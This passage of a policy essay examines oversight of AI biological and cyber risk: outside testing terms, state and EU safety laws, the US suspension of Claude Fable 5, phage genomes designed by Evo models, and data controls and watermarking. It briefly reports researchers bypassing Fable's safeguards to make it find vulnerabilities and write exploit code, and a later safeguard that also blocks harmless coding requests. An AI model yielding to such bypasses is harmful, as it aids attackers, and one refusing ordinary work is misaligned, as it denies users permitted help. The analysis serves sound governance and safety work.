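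The wording of the threshold has changed too. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database that tracks company policies, records that CB-2 used to mean helping moderately resourced teams with expert support. It now requires a model to be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, which may be right, but the new wording appears harder to meet. When the same company writes, interprets and applies a threshold, an outsider should check whether each revision would have changed the rating of any existing model.

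### Terms to settle before the test

SecureBio had pre-release access to GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. In those eight days it ran its question sets and computer tasks and held its expert conversations. It did not systematically test whether a determined user could get round the safeguards, so it remained uncertain how strong they were. Short testing periods favour quick tests, which are often the least like real use. The agreement should set a minimum testing period that starts when the tester receives a near-final version of the model, and allow more time if the company later makes a significant change. Otherwise, the published results may describe a version that the public never uses.

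Testers need versions of a model both with and without safeguards. The version without safeguards shows what someone who steals or jailbreaks the model might get from it, while the finished product shows what ordinary users can get. OpenAI switched off its biological content filters for the GPT-5.5 test, so SecureBio could draw no clear conclusion about how accurately the released product would refuse dangerous requests. SecureBio tested Sol's safeguards only after OpenAI had released the model to a limited group of organisations. Its finding that Sol refused just 66% of high-risk requests could therefore inform a wider release but not the first one.

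**Classified knowledge.** Government scientists may know how real weapons programmes failed and what advice would have helped them. They can use that knowledge to write more realistic tests, but they may be unable to show the company what its model got wrong, leaving it with a bad result it cannot investigate or fix. To avoid this, the government and the company can arrange security clearance for a few company employees and agree on what the government will publish in unclassified form. The government should at least say publicly whether the secret results changed the overall conclusion. SecureBio similarly states in its own reports whether anything it has removed materially affects its findings.

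Testers should be free to publish their results, because a company that controls publication can choose the most flattering comparison, as xAI did when it emphasised Grok's rank among the models tested. SecureBio lets companies read its reports in advance and ask it to remove confidential business information, but they cannot remove unfavourable results. SecureBio also publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's when disclosure is appropriate. Some secrecy is still necessary, because a detailed account of a successful test could help an attacker. The tester, not the company, should decide what is too dangerous to publish after consulting scientists and government officials.

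SecureBio's published practices allow it to decline a test and to report its conclusions, but not to stop a release. If a tester can only advise, the company may launch the model on schedule even after the tester finds a serious problem. A veto would go too far, because it would give a small private organisation power over a major product without public accountability. A reasonable compromise would require the company to answer a serious objection in writing before release, and to delay or restrict the disputed capability while a government body or a second tester reviews it. Restriction is practical; for example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one underlying model that the company released in two forms, with extra biological safeguards on the form available for general use.

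All these terms are weaker if the tester needs the company's goodwill. SecureBio accepts money from some companies to cover its costs, discloses it and refuses any payment that depends on the results. But even an unpaid tester needs access to the next model. A company can respond to a critical report by offering less testing time or fewer model versions, and an outsider would struggle to prove that this was a punishment. SecureBio did publish Sol's poor refusal score, which is evidence that it can criticise a company it works with. In the same report, it thanked OpenAI for the opportunity and said it looked forward to further work with AI companies.

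The testers, the test writers and the companies also overlap. *SecureBio*, an online profile of the organisation, lists several automated tests that SecureBio helped develop for Anthropic, and OpenAI also uses SecureBio's virology questions. Shared tests make models easier to compare, but a gap in one will affect several companies' decisions at once. The field is also small enough for people to move between outside testing and the companies. Hindustan Times reports that Chen Bo Calvin Zhang, who worked on a 2026 study of how much AI helps novices with computer-based biology, joined OpenAI in June 2026. Such moves can bring expertise into companies, but they make it harder to find reviewers with no past or prospective connection to them.

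A standing agreement would make testers less dependent on the company for access. The company would promise the same minimum access to every model above a stated capability level, regardless of what the tester had said about the previous one. It would also accept more than one tester and let an outside party choose at least one of them. Researchers who study open-weight models already have this independence because they can download the models without asking the company.

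## Turning AI companies' safety policies into duties others can check

OpenAI and Anthropic set thresholds for their models' biological risk in safety policies they wrote themselves. Each policy also describes how the company will test its models and what safeguards it will apply to any that reach a threshold.

A company can rewrite its own safety policy whenever it likes. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A reasonable argument for the change is that a careful company that pauses alone may let a careless one overtake it. But a pledge to pause matters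 most when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic could withdraw this one without anyone's permission.

A law can make such promises harder to break or abandon. It can require a company to publish its policy and undergo outside audits, penalise violations, or set a minimum that every policy must meet. Congress has done none of this for AI in general, and no federal law establishes broad authority to regulate AI (Legis1, 2026, summarising a Congressional Research Service report). The binding rules come from US states and the European Union.

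### Penalising a company for breaking its own policy

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires developers of "frontier models" with annual revenue above $500 million to write, publish and follow a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". Frontier models are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it is foreseeable and material and involves a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage. This includes the risk that a model will contribute to such an incident by helping someone, as an expert could, to make or release a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon.

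The definition excludes information that people can find in "substantially similar form" outside an AI model, which fits the idea of uplift. However, a model can make public information more useful to an attacker by selecting, combining and correcting it. A company and a regulator could disagree over whether the result is still substantially similar to the published sources.

SB 53 lets each company set its own thresholds. The company's framework must describe how it sets them, applies safeguards, uses outside testers and protects its model weights, but the law sets no minimum standard for any of these. A company could choose a very high threshold for dangerous biological capability and still comply, as long as it described the threshold and followed it. It could also weaken its framework later, for example by dropping a promise to pause, if it published the new version and a justification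 within 30 days.

The promises in a company's framework are binding until the company changes it. A large developer that violates its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek. The maximum was $10 million before legislators amended the bill, according to a California Legislature analysis. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered by these duties and a far smaller share for the largest.

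Under SB 53, the public sees the company's framework and, with each new model, summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside testers, though the company can remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details. The law does not require anyone outside the company to check its claims, so enforcement depends heavily on insiders reporting violations. It protects employees who manage these risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that transparency alone is not enough.

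New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended act has the same core template as California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, her office announced penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

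### Adding an annual audit

In July 2026, Illinois became the third state to adopt this template. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the state's law, SB 315, the first in the United States to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit requirement as a shift from self-reported compliance to verification.

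The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's wording on biological weapons. Audits under the act begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, if that is later. The auditor must have access to technical expertise in AI safety, and the company cannot make the auditor's payment depend on the findings.

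The company must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. It may require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor then reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. Latham & Watkins puts the maximum penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

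Auditing improves on self-reporting, but the auditor checks whether the company follows the law and its own framework, not whether the framework is strict enough. Suppose a company promises extra safeguards for any model that scores above 60% on a biology test, and its new model scores 58%. The auditor can check whether the company ran the test properly and reported the right score. But the company can pass the audit even if the threshold should have been 40%.

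State officials who ask for the audit report are entitled only to a redacted version, so they may have to assess a serious finding without seeing all the evidence for it. An annual audit is also slow for companies that release new models every few months, so an auditor could discover a skipped biological test long after the public began using the model.

Two other California proposals deal with auditors. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let the Attorney General approve private bodies to certify AI models. It would have rewarded developers for accepting checks by giving those with certified models a defence in some injury lawsuits, whereas Illinois uses fines. But a lax certifier could give legal protection to a company that had not earned it. AB 1405 would require auditors of AI systems to enrol with the state and give the public a way to report their misconduct.

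### Giving the regulator a larger role

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents. These risks include AI making biological weapons easier to develop, according to the Act's introductory text. Cooley groups parts of the Act with the California and New York laws because they all generally require developers to assess and disclose how they manage risk. However, the European regulator has more power to question what a company discloses.

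Independent experts drafted a code of practice that explains how developers can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that declines must show that it complies with the Act in another way. Signatories must assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They define their own risk levels and decide which are acceptable, but they must justify those decisions to the European Commission's AI Office, which receives their frameworks and their reports on individual models. The code also calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions, such as when a new model closely resembles one the company has already shown to be safe.

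The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw the model, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California.

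| | Who sets the thresholds | Who checks compliance | What the public sees | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy alone | The company | Anyone the company invites | Whatever the company publishes | None |
| EU AI Act and code | The company, which justifies them to the Commission | The Commission, and outside evaluators in many cases | Summaries where the code considers them necessary | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
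| California's SB 53 | The company | The Attorney General, with no required audit | The framework, changes to it and summaries of risk assessments | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | The company | State officials, with no required audit | Much the same as in California | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The company | An independent auditor every year from 2028, and the Attorney General | The same as in California, plus a redacted audit report | $1 million, then $3 million |

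### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord has no legal force, although NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding".

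Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. An overseer can ask companies difficult questions and embarrass those that break their commitments, but the accord gives the overseer no power to fine a company or make it accept an auditor's findings.

State law could discourage companies from breaking some of these promises. SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from making materially false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company that falsely claimed to have the accord's controls in place could face a penalty in California. However, a company could still leave the accord openly without breaking that rule.

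### How the government suspended Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government restricted two AI models without using a safety law or an agreed standard. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards for general use, and only a small group of partners could use Mythos. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic by letter to bar foreign nationals from both models. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* notes that the order covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's employees.

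Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it complied with the government's order by suspending Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all users worldwide. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model and warns that even customers with only American staff could lose service.

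The dispute concerned cybersecurity, not biology. Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards and get it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic said that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the decision at a congressional hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and pointed to CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, as the body responsible for such assessments. He also said that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. R Street reports that Anthropic complained the letter gave no specific national security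 reason. Outsiders therefore had Anthropic's explanation of why the risk was small but no comparable explanation of the government's view that it was large.

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, although the order covered foreign nationals from every country. The letter also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

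The main legal question is whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. US rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable over the internet receives answers without seeing the model's weights or source code. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release.

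The government could reply that foreign companies can copy some of a model's abilities by training their own model on its answers to a huge number of questions. The Harvard essay finds this unconvincing because the export rules do not treat sharing the version of a program that a computer runs with a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though people can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The essay calls the order's legal basis "novel and uncertain", and a company challenged the order in court on 23 June.

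After negotiating with Anthropic, the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos again on 26 June, and Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable returned to the public the next day with a new safeguard that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests. Mythos remained limited to approved organisations. Anthropic says CAISI researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the government shut off a widely used product for more than two weeks even though its own specialists thought highly of the original safeguards.

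### What an access standard would have changed

The government acted three days after release, and that speed could be valuable in a biological emergency. SB 53, by contrast, provides for fines after a violation but no power to suspend a model. The order took effect easily because Anthropic, unlike the developer of an open-weight model, controlled access to both models.

But nobody had agreed in advance how serious a flaw had to be before the government would intervene, what evidence it would need, or what the company would have to do to restore access. The government went from a voluntary system to a near-total ban with few of the intermediate steps that Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid depends on.

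Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau can restrict models if they do not follow the process in the President's June executive order. That process is voluntary and allows a company to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. The threat of restriction may persuade companies to cooperate, but they cannot learn from it which results would lead to a ban. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners. OpenAI objected to making such a process the long-term default.

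Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) suggests that Commerce may have no alternative to private, one-off orders unless the government considers broader safety rules. Legislators who dislike such orders therefore need to provide a better alternative. Anthropic itself wants "strong regulation" that applies equally to all frontier developers.

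Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners have begun drafting a common way to rate jailbreaks. They propose rating each one by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs to use it and how easily people can find it. The partners designed these criteria for hacking, but drafters of biosecurity standards could adapt them, for example by rating how much uplift a jailbreak gives in biology.

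A biological access standard also has to specify who can keep using a model while experts investigate. Nationality is a poor test because it would cut off a foreign vaccine researcher at an American university but let a malicious American keep access. Managed access would fit the danger better, but companies would need to set it up before an emergency, since Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice.

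### How much of the detail companies should write

All the laws described here leave much of the detail to companies, which know their own systems best and can act quickly. Anthropic trained its new safeguard for Fable in less than three weeks. If a statute had prescribed the old one, the company might have had to wait for legislators to amend it before improving the safeguard.

However, companies have a commercial reason to choose lenient thresholds. Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* considers their safety frameworks useful but criticises them as unstandardised and vulnerable to competitive pressure. Without a common measure, an outsider cannot tell whether one company's "High" threshold marks the same level of danger as another's "CB-1".

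Penalties for violating a framework can also discourage companies from making strong promises. Suppose one company promises to delay a release if outside biologists object, while another promises only to consider their views. If both consider the same objection and release their models anyway, only the first has violated its framework and can be penalized.

Supporters of company-written rules can reply that publication lets customers, employees and legislators compare the two frameworks and press the second company to do better. This may help, but customers who want a capable model have little reason to avoid one whose main danger is to other people. Supporters can also argue that a fixed threshold would soon become outdated as models and tests change. That is a good reason to keep the number out of the statute, but a technical body could still set a common threshold and revise it regularly.

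The Belfer Center proposes that the government define the safety outcomes, that NIST or CAISI supply technical standards and that licensed private auditors enforce them. Companies could still choose their own safeguards. This system would work better if a company could strengthen a safeguard immediately but needed approval to raise a danger threshold or withdraw a commitment. That would preserve most of the speed that makes company-written rules attractive and prevent a company from relaxing its rules just before a difficult release.

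### A checklist for auditing a company's policy

An auditor cannot properly check whether a company followed its safety policy unless the policy sets a measurable threshold and a definite consequence, however good the company's records are. The examples below are invented.

| Question to ask | Wording an auditor can check | Wording an auditor cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers action? | A score above 50% on a named test, with a stated method for counting refusals | A "significant" level of biological risk |
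| Whose uplift matters? | A person with no laboratory training who has two months and internet access | "Malicious actors" |
| When does testing happen? | Before release, on the final version, and again after any major change | "Regularly" |
| What happens after a bad result? | No release until the safeguards pass a specified test | The company will "consider further measures" |
| Who decides? | A named officer signs the decision and gives written reasons | "Leadership" reviews the results |
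| What evidence survives? | Full results, model versions and objections, kept for five years | A summary of the findings |
| Who can make exceptions? | Two named officers, who record each exception and tell the auditor | Exceptions "where appropriate" |
| How can the policy change? | The company publishes every version and shows whether each change alters any model's rating | The company may update the policy "from time to time" |
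| Can an outsider repeat the work? | The auditor chooses a sample of tests and has an independent team rerun them | The auditor reads the company's report |

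## Setting rules for biological AI models and data in research

Most laws written for large AI companies do not cover biological AI models. California's SB 53, for example, applies only to general-purpose models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and its main duties fall on companies with high revenue. Computing power is a rough guide to what a general-purpose model can do, but a poor one in biology, where, as Hindustan Times points out, a relatively lightweight model can design new viruses that infect bacteria. Rules based on computing power or revenue can therefore miss a small model with dangerous abilities.

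Company standards also depend on the developer having staff to carry them out. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group and pays outside firms to attack its models. A university model may come from a handful of researchers, including a doctoral student who may leave before anyone finds a fault, and it may not earn any money to pay for an annual audit. Many of these researchers also publish their model's weights, so they could not later suspend it the way Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5.

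Some university laboratories build in safeguards. According to Princeton University, CRISPR-GPT, an AI assistant for gene editing, checks that users have read a set of guidelines and understood the risk before they proceed. This may prevent careless mistakes, but it won't stop someone who lies.

### How AI designed 16 working viral genomes

Academic AI models can already design working bacteriophages, or phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) reports the first complete genomes designed by generative AI. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, used the models Evo 1 and Evo 2, which learn patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. They generated thousands of candidate genomes, chose the most promising by computer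 and tested nearly 300 in the laboratory, of which 16 produced working phages.

The phages may have medical uses, because doctors are looking for ways to treat antibiotic-resistant infections. King and colleagues tested a mixture of their phages on two strains of *E. coli* that had become resistant to the natural phage they based the designs on. The mixture quickly overcame the resistance of both strains, whereas a comparable mixture of natural phages did not.

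As a precaution, the team used a well-studied phage as its template and a harmless strain of *E. coli* as the host. Phages do not infect people, which is one reason the work was safe to do in the laboratory, according to Science News' *AI generated its first working genome*. The researchers worked at the biosafety level appropriate for phages and took further precautions. The developers of Evo 2 had also excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi, from its training data. King and colleagues advise anyone designing whole genomes to consult safety and security professionals throughout the project.

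The results indicate that AI can compose a small viral genome when it has a well-understood template to follow, in this case one with only 11 genes. This is a narrower conclusion than Scientific American's warning that the work "may pose immense danger to human health". In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, the phage researcher Simon Jackson notes that only about 5% of the designs worked and that half of the working phages had acquired mutations, so natural evolution had probably improved them. Jordi García Ojalvo, a systems biologist, considers the risk lower than that from ordinary language models because a laboratory has to test the genomes one by one.

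These are good reasons not to read the study as a step toward someone using a chatbot to start an epidemic. But the success rate may improve, and the study provides little evidence about human viruses. Evo 2's developers had excluded the relevant data from its training, so the results don't show what a model trained on that data could do.

### Six decisions in the life of a model

The phage project passed through decisions that arise with most biological models. Different people make each one, and each can add a safeguard.

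| Decision | Who makes it | Available safeguard | Cost to science | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Government agencies, charities and companies | Grant terms that require a risk assessment and a release plan | More paperwork and slower grants | The terms do not bind people who use other money |
| Training data | The research team and the databases it uses | Leaving out dangerous viruses, or restricting new data about them | Less useful models for vaccine and antiviral research | Other people may add the data later |
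| Evaluation | The team and outside testers | Tests for dangerous abilities before release | Time and scarce specialists | Computer tests predict laboratory results poorly |
| Release | The team and its institution | Managed access | Other scientists find it harder to check and extend the work | Nobody can recall published weights |
| Publication | Authors and journals | A security review and the removal of sensitive details | Delay and less complete papers | The work may already be public as a preprint |
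| Later use | Users, hosting sites and DNA suppliers | Watermarks and synthesis screening | Little loss of quality in early tests | Watermarks appear only on designs from models that use them |

Early decisions matter more at a university than at an AI company, because a university often gives up control of a model when it releases it. A funder can ask for a data and release plan before anyone trains the model, whereas the weights may have been online for months by the time a journal receives the paper.

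### Controlling the training data

Leaving dangerous data out of training has an advantage over a filter or a user agreement because every copy of the model has the same gap. King and colleagues report that the exclusions prevent the pretrained Evo 2 models from designing viruses of eukaryotes, including those that cause human disease. That claim covers the models as released, and it is not third-party verification because the team includes some of the models' developers.

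Anyone who downloads a model can train it further. Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026) reports that Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security warns that others could do this with public virus data, without adopting the original developer's safeguards. Leaving virus data out of a model's training therefore offers less protection if that data remains public.

Pannu and her co-authors proposed in *Science* in February 2026, with the support of more than 100 researchers, that governments control access to a "narrow band of new and sensitive pathogen data" and leave most biological data open. They based the idea on health research, where scientists can study sensitive patient records under rules that protect privacy. Under such a graded system, anyone could download ordinary sequences, but researchers who wanted restricted data would first have to show who they were and why they needed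 it.

The proposal covers new data because governments cannot recall what people have already downloaded. It also needs a list of the data that matters, but Pannu says no expert-backed framework identifies which datasets pose a meaningful risk, so developers who exclude viral data are guessing about what to leave out. In testimony to the US House of Representatives, Pannu (2025) asked Congress to have the White House science office (OSTP) write a framework for data controls and to give CAISI authority to define the small set of biological models that pose risks to society. Most laboratories would then know that the extra rules did not apply to them.

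### Testing and releasing the model

The *Science* proposal also criticizes developers for sometimes releasing biological models "without conducting basic safety assessments". A small team may not know which tests to run, and the phage study shows why choosing them is difficult. King and colleagues selected nearly 300 genomes from thousands to build, yet about 95% of them failed in the laboratory. A computer test can therefore make a model look more capable than it is. Laboratory tests would be more reliable, but nobody should make a dangerous virus to find out whether a model can design one. Testers have to use harmless biology as a substitute, as OpenAI did when it assessed GPT-6 Astra.

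The phage team let anyone download all the specially trained models used in its work, according to Asimov Press' *AI-Designed Phages*. Open release lets other laboratories check the results and develop treatments. It is defensible for models aimed at phages that infect harmless bacteria, but would be much harder to defend for a model trained on human viruses.

Managed access lets developers change their minds later. The St Kitts Nevis Observer reports that Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab will get this kind of access to OpenAI's most capable relevant models, through the company's Rosalind Biodefense programme, and to biological models developed by Basecamp Research, a British company. Those companies are dealing with one known institution, but a university laboratory that restricted a popular model might have to judge requests from thousands of strangers, with no staff for the job and no fair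 way to assess applicants from unfamiliar institutes.

A shared service could do that vetting for many universities. IBBIS, the biosecurity non-profit, already controls access to the sensitive data from Microsoft's study of DNA screening. For a riskier model, the service could let approved users run it online without downloading the weights. Hosting a model this way would cost more and would frustrate researchers who need to modify it, so it makes sense only for the few models that a competent tester has found dangerous.

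### What a watermark can tell a DNA supplier

A watermark in a model's output can help other people establish where a design came from. Google DeepMind announced a family of watermarking methods for biology on 30 September 2026. *SynthID Bio* (Kohli, Stutz and colleagues, 2026) presents them as a way to strengthen both biosecurity and scientific integrity. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* explains that, in the version for protein sequences, an algorithm adjusts the choice of certain amino acids to leave a hidden pattern. A DNA supplier that receives the design can use a key to detect the pattern and check that it matches what the customer has said about the order.

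A watermark must not impair the protein's function. Help Net Security's *Google's SynthID Bio can watermark AI-designed protein binders without breaking them* (2026) reports laboratory tests on proteins designed to attach to three different targets. On all three, watermarked designs succeeded as often as unmarked ones and attached as strongly. These results are encouraging for one kind of protein, but they don't establish that enzymes or other proteins would tolerate watermarking as well. DeepMind has also worked with the Stanford and Arc researchers to watermark the genome of a phage designed with Evo 2, and early tests indicate that the marked phages work.

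A second version marks the predicted three-dimensional structure of a protein. DeepMind retrained a small part of AlphaFold 3 to build the watermark into the model's weights, so anyone who runs the model gets a marked structure. This suits open release because the developer doesn't have to supervise each user. DeepMind calls detection near-perfect, but its blog post gives no detection rate, according to Help Net Security.

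A watermark is most useful for clearing harmless orders. Suppliers increasingly receive AI-designed sequences that resemble nothing in their databases, and checking each one by hand can hold up research. A mark from a model with good safeguards gives the supplier some reason to think the order is safe. The mark is much less reassuring if anyone can use the model, because it identifies the tool and not the user. A missing mark also proves little, since most existing models don't add one and natural sequences have none.

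DeepMind acknowledges that it has not yet made the watermark resistant to deliberate tampering, and proposes combining it with records of a design's origin or central collections of AI-generated data. Public databases could also use watermarks to label artificial entries, which would help keep mistakes out of later biosecurity decisions. Universities are working on the same problem. *Securing the Language of Life* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a watermark for DNA models that carries over into the proteins the DNA encodes. Suppliers will need common detection standards, or they may have to run a different check for every developer.

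### What the July 2026 US policy requires

The US government has set binding conditions for risky biological research, but they have little effect on AI models themselves. The new policy (United States Government, 2026), dated 20 July and released on 28 July, replaces the 2024 rules on pathogen research. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could seriously damage society by making a biological agent more harmful in specified ways, such as helping it spread or resist treatment. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, whereas the new policy considers the possible consequences of the research. This approach is better suited to AI-designed organisms, which would not appear on any list.

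The policy applies when researchers plan to make or modify a dangerous agent that resulted from computational work. It does not prohibit "purely computational" research, including building models or using them to design new biological agents, unless the research involves a country, institution or person on a US list of concern. Suppose a federally funded team trained a model on data about dangerous viruses, published the weights and then proposed to make one of the model's designs. The policy would apply to making the design, but it would not prohibit training the model or publishing the weights, even though nobody can reverse publication.

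OSTP will convene officials from several agencies to monitor developments in AI and biology. The policy sets no deadline for this group and gives it no power to restrict a model. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that the administration chose monitoring over a ban on funding biological research that uses AI.

Before applying for federal money, the lead scientist must decide whether the proposed work could meet the definition of dangerous research and confirm the answer in writing. The scientist must consider technological and informational risks as well as biological ones. If the work might qualify, the scientist and a university review group must weigh its risks and benefits. They then write a plan to keep it within the rules, which can include cybersecurity measures and early notice to a journal. If a project unexpectedly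 becomes dangerous, the scientist must stop it and notify the university and the funder within 24 hours. This duty could matter for AI-designed organisms, which may behave in ways their makers do not expect.

By mid-January 2027, universities that receive federal life sciences money must have a review group, a named official and annual training. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* stresses that they must evaluate all their life sciences research, not only projects that already look risky. The definition of life sciences includes bioinformatics, so universities must also evaluate computational projects, even those the policy would then allow. Institutions without federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to do the same.

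Funding agencies must check the scientists' statements and send borderline proposals to a single independent review body, which should normally make a recommendation within 90 days. Each year, the body may randomly audit up to 25% of the statements that report no concern. The penalties resemble those in the federal policy on DNA purchases and include losing life sciences funding for up to five years.

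The policy says that journals "should consider" special review procedures for potentially dangerous research, but it does not require them to do so or penalize them for publishing without such procedures.

The phage study would probably be allowed under these rules, because phages confined to a harmless laboratory bacterium are unlikely to seriously harm society. The policy might also allow much riskier modelling, as long as nobody planned to use the results in a laboratory.

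### Why biosafety committees struggle with software

Laboratory oversight in the United States depends on the kind of experiment and the biological agent involved, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*. A university biosafety committee can ask which organism a team will use, where the team will keep it and who can enter the room. But an AI model has no containment level, and its risk depends on the training data, what users can add to the model and how many copies exist. A biologist may have no way to judge any of these.

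The July policy does little to fill that gap. Each university's new review group must have at least five members with expertise in the life sciences, and the policy encourages universities to include members of their biosafety committee. The policy does not require anyone who understands machine learning. The list of specialists for the national review body includes microbiology, law enforcement and cybersecurity but not AI, though the body can add other fields.

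A committee normally approves an experiment before it starts, when nobody may yet know what a model will be able to do. Long after approval, someone at another institution can change the model by retraining it or connecting it to an AI agent. An annual review of the original project would not reveal this.

Pannu asked Congress to ensure that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which is modernising its biosafety oversight, addresses the use of AI in biological design. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends objective criteria for deciding what counts as dangerous gain-of-function research. Clear criteria would help different universities reach the same decision about the same experiment, but they would not help a committee work out how to test a model. It would be more practical for committees to keep responsibility for laboratory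 work and refer the few worrying models to CAISI or a shared specialist panel, which could gain experience that no single university would.

### Open science against restriction

Scientists who favour openness can point to existing benefits. The Evo models learned from millions of published genomes, and phages designed with them overcame bacterial resistance that natural phages could not. Open models also let outsiders find errors and let researchers outside rich institutions take part. Broad restrictions would fall mainly on harmless work. CAS, a scientific information service, found that most of the 11,259 documents it examined on AI and genomes concerned prediction and clinical uses, not design.

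In a newspaper commentary, Ian Lipkin and Baruch Fischhoff defend gain-of-function research, arguing that knowing how genetic changes affect a microbe is essential to detecting, preventing and treating pandemic diseases. The same reasoning would support models that help vaccine developers anticipate how a virus may change. In *Headwinds and harm*, Wain-Hobson replies that they confuse ordinary research with the dangerous kind, and asks for one example in which the dangerous kind led to a test, drug or vaccine. His challenge concerns laboratory experiments and has less force against models, which can be useful without anyone making a dangerous virus.

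The case for restriction is that nobody can withdraw a dataset or model once thousands of people have copied it, while a government that restricts a dataset unnecessarily can open it a year later. Pannu argues that experts have repeatedly failed to predict AI's capabilities, so waiting for proof of danger could mean acting too late. She wants legitimate researchers to have the data, but objects to "posting it anonymously on the internet where no one can track who downloads it".

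For new data on the most dangerous viruses, her argument is stronger, provided the restricted set stays small. Evo 2 offers some support, since its developers left out viruses that infect humans and the model could still design useful phages. That result does not show how much the omission hinders work on human vaccines. Researchers could safely estimate part of this effect by training two models on harmless viruses, leaving one family out of the second model's data, and comparing how well each predicts that family's behaviour.

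Qualified scientists at little-known institutions are the most likely to lose out if the system is badly run. Pannu and her co-authors ask governments to ensure that biosecurity rules do not shut out researchers from less wealthy institutions or countries. An access service would need published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal. Without these, reviewers may approve applicants just because they have heard of their universities.

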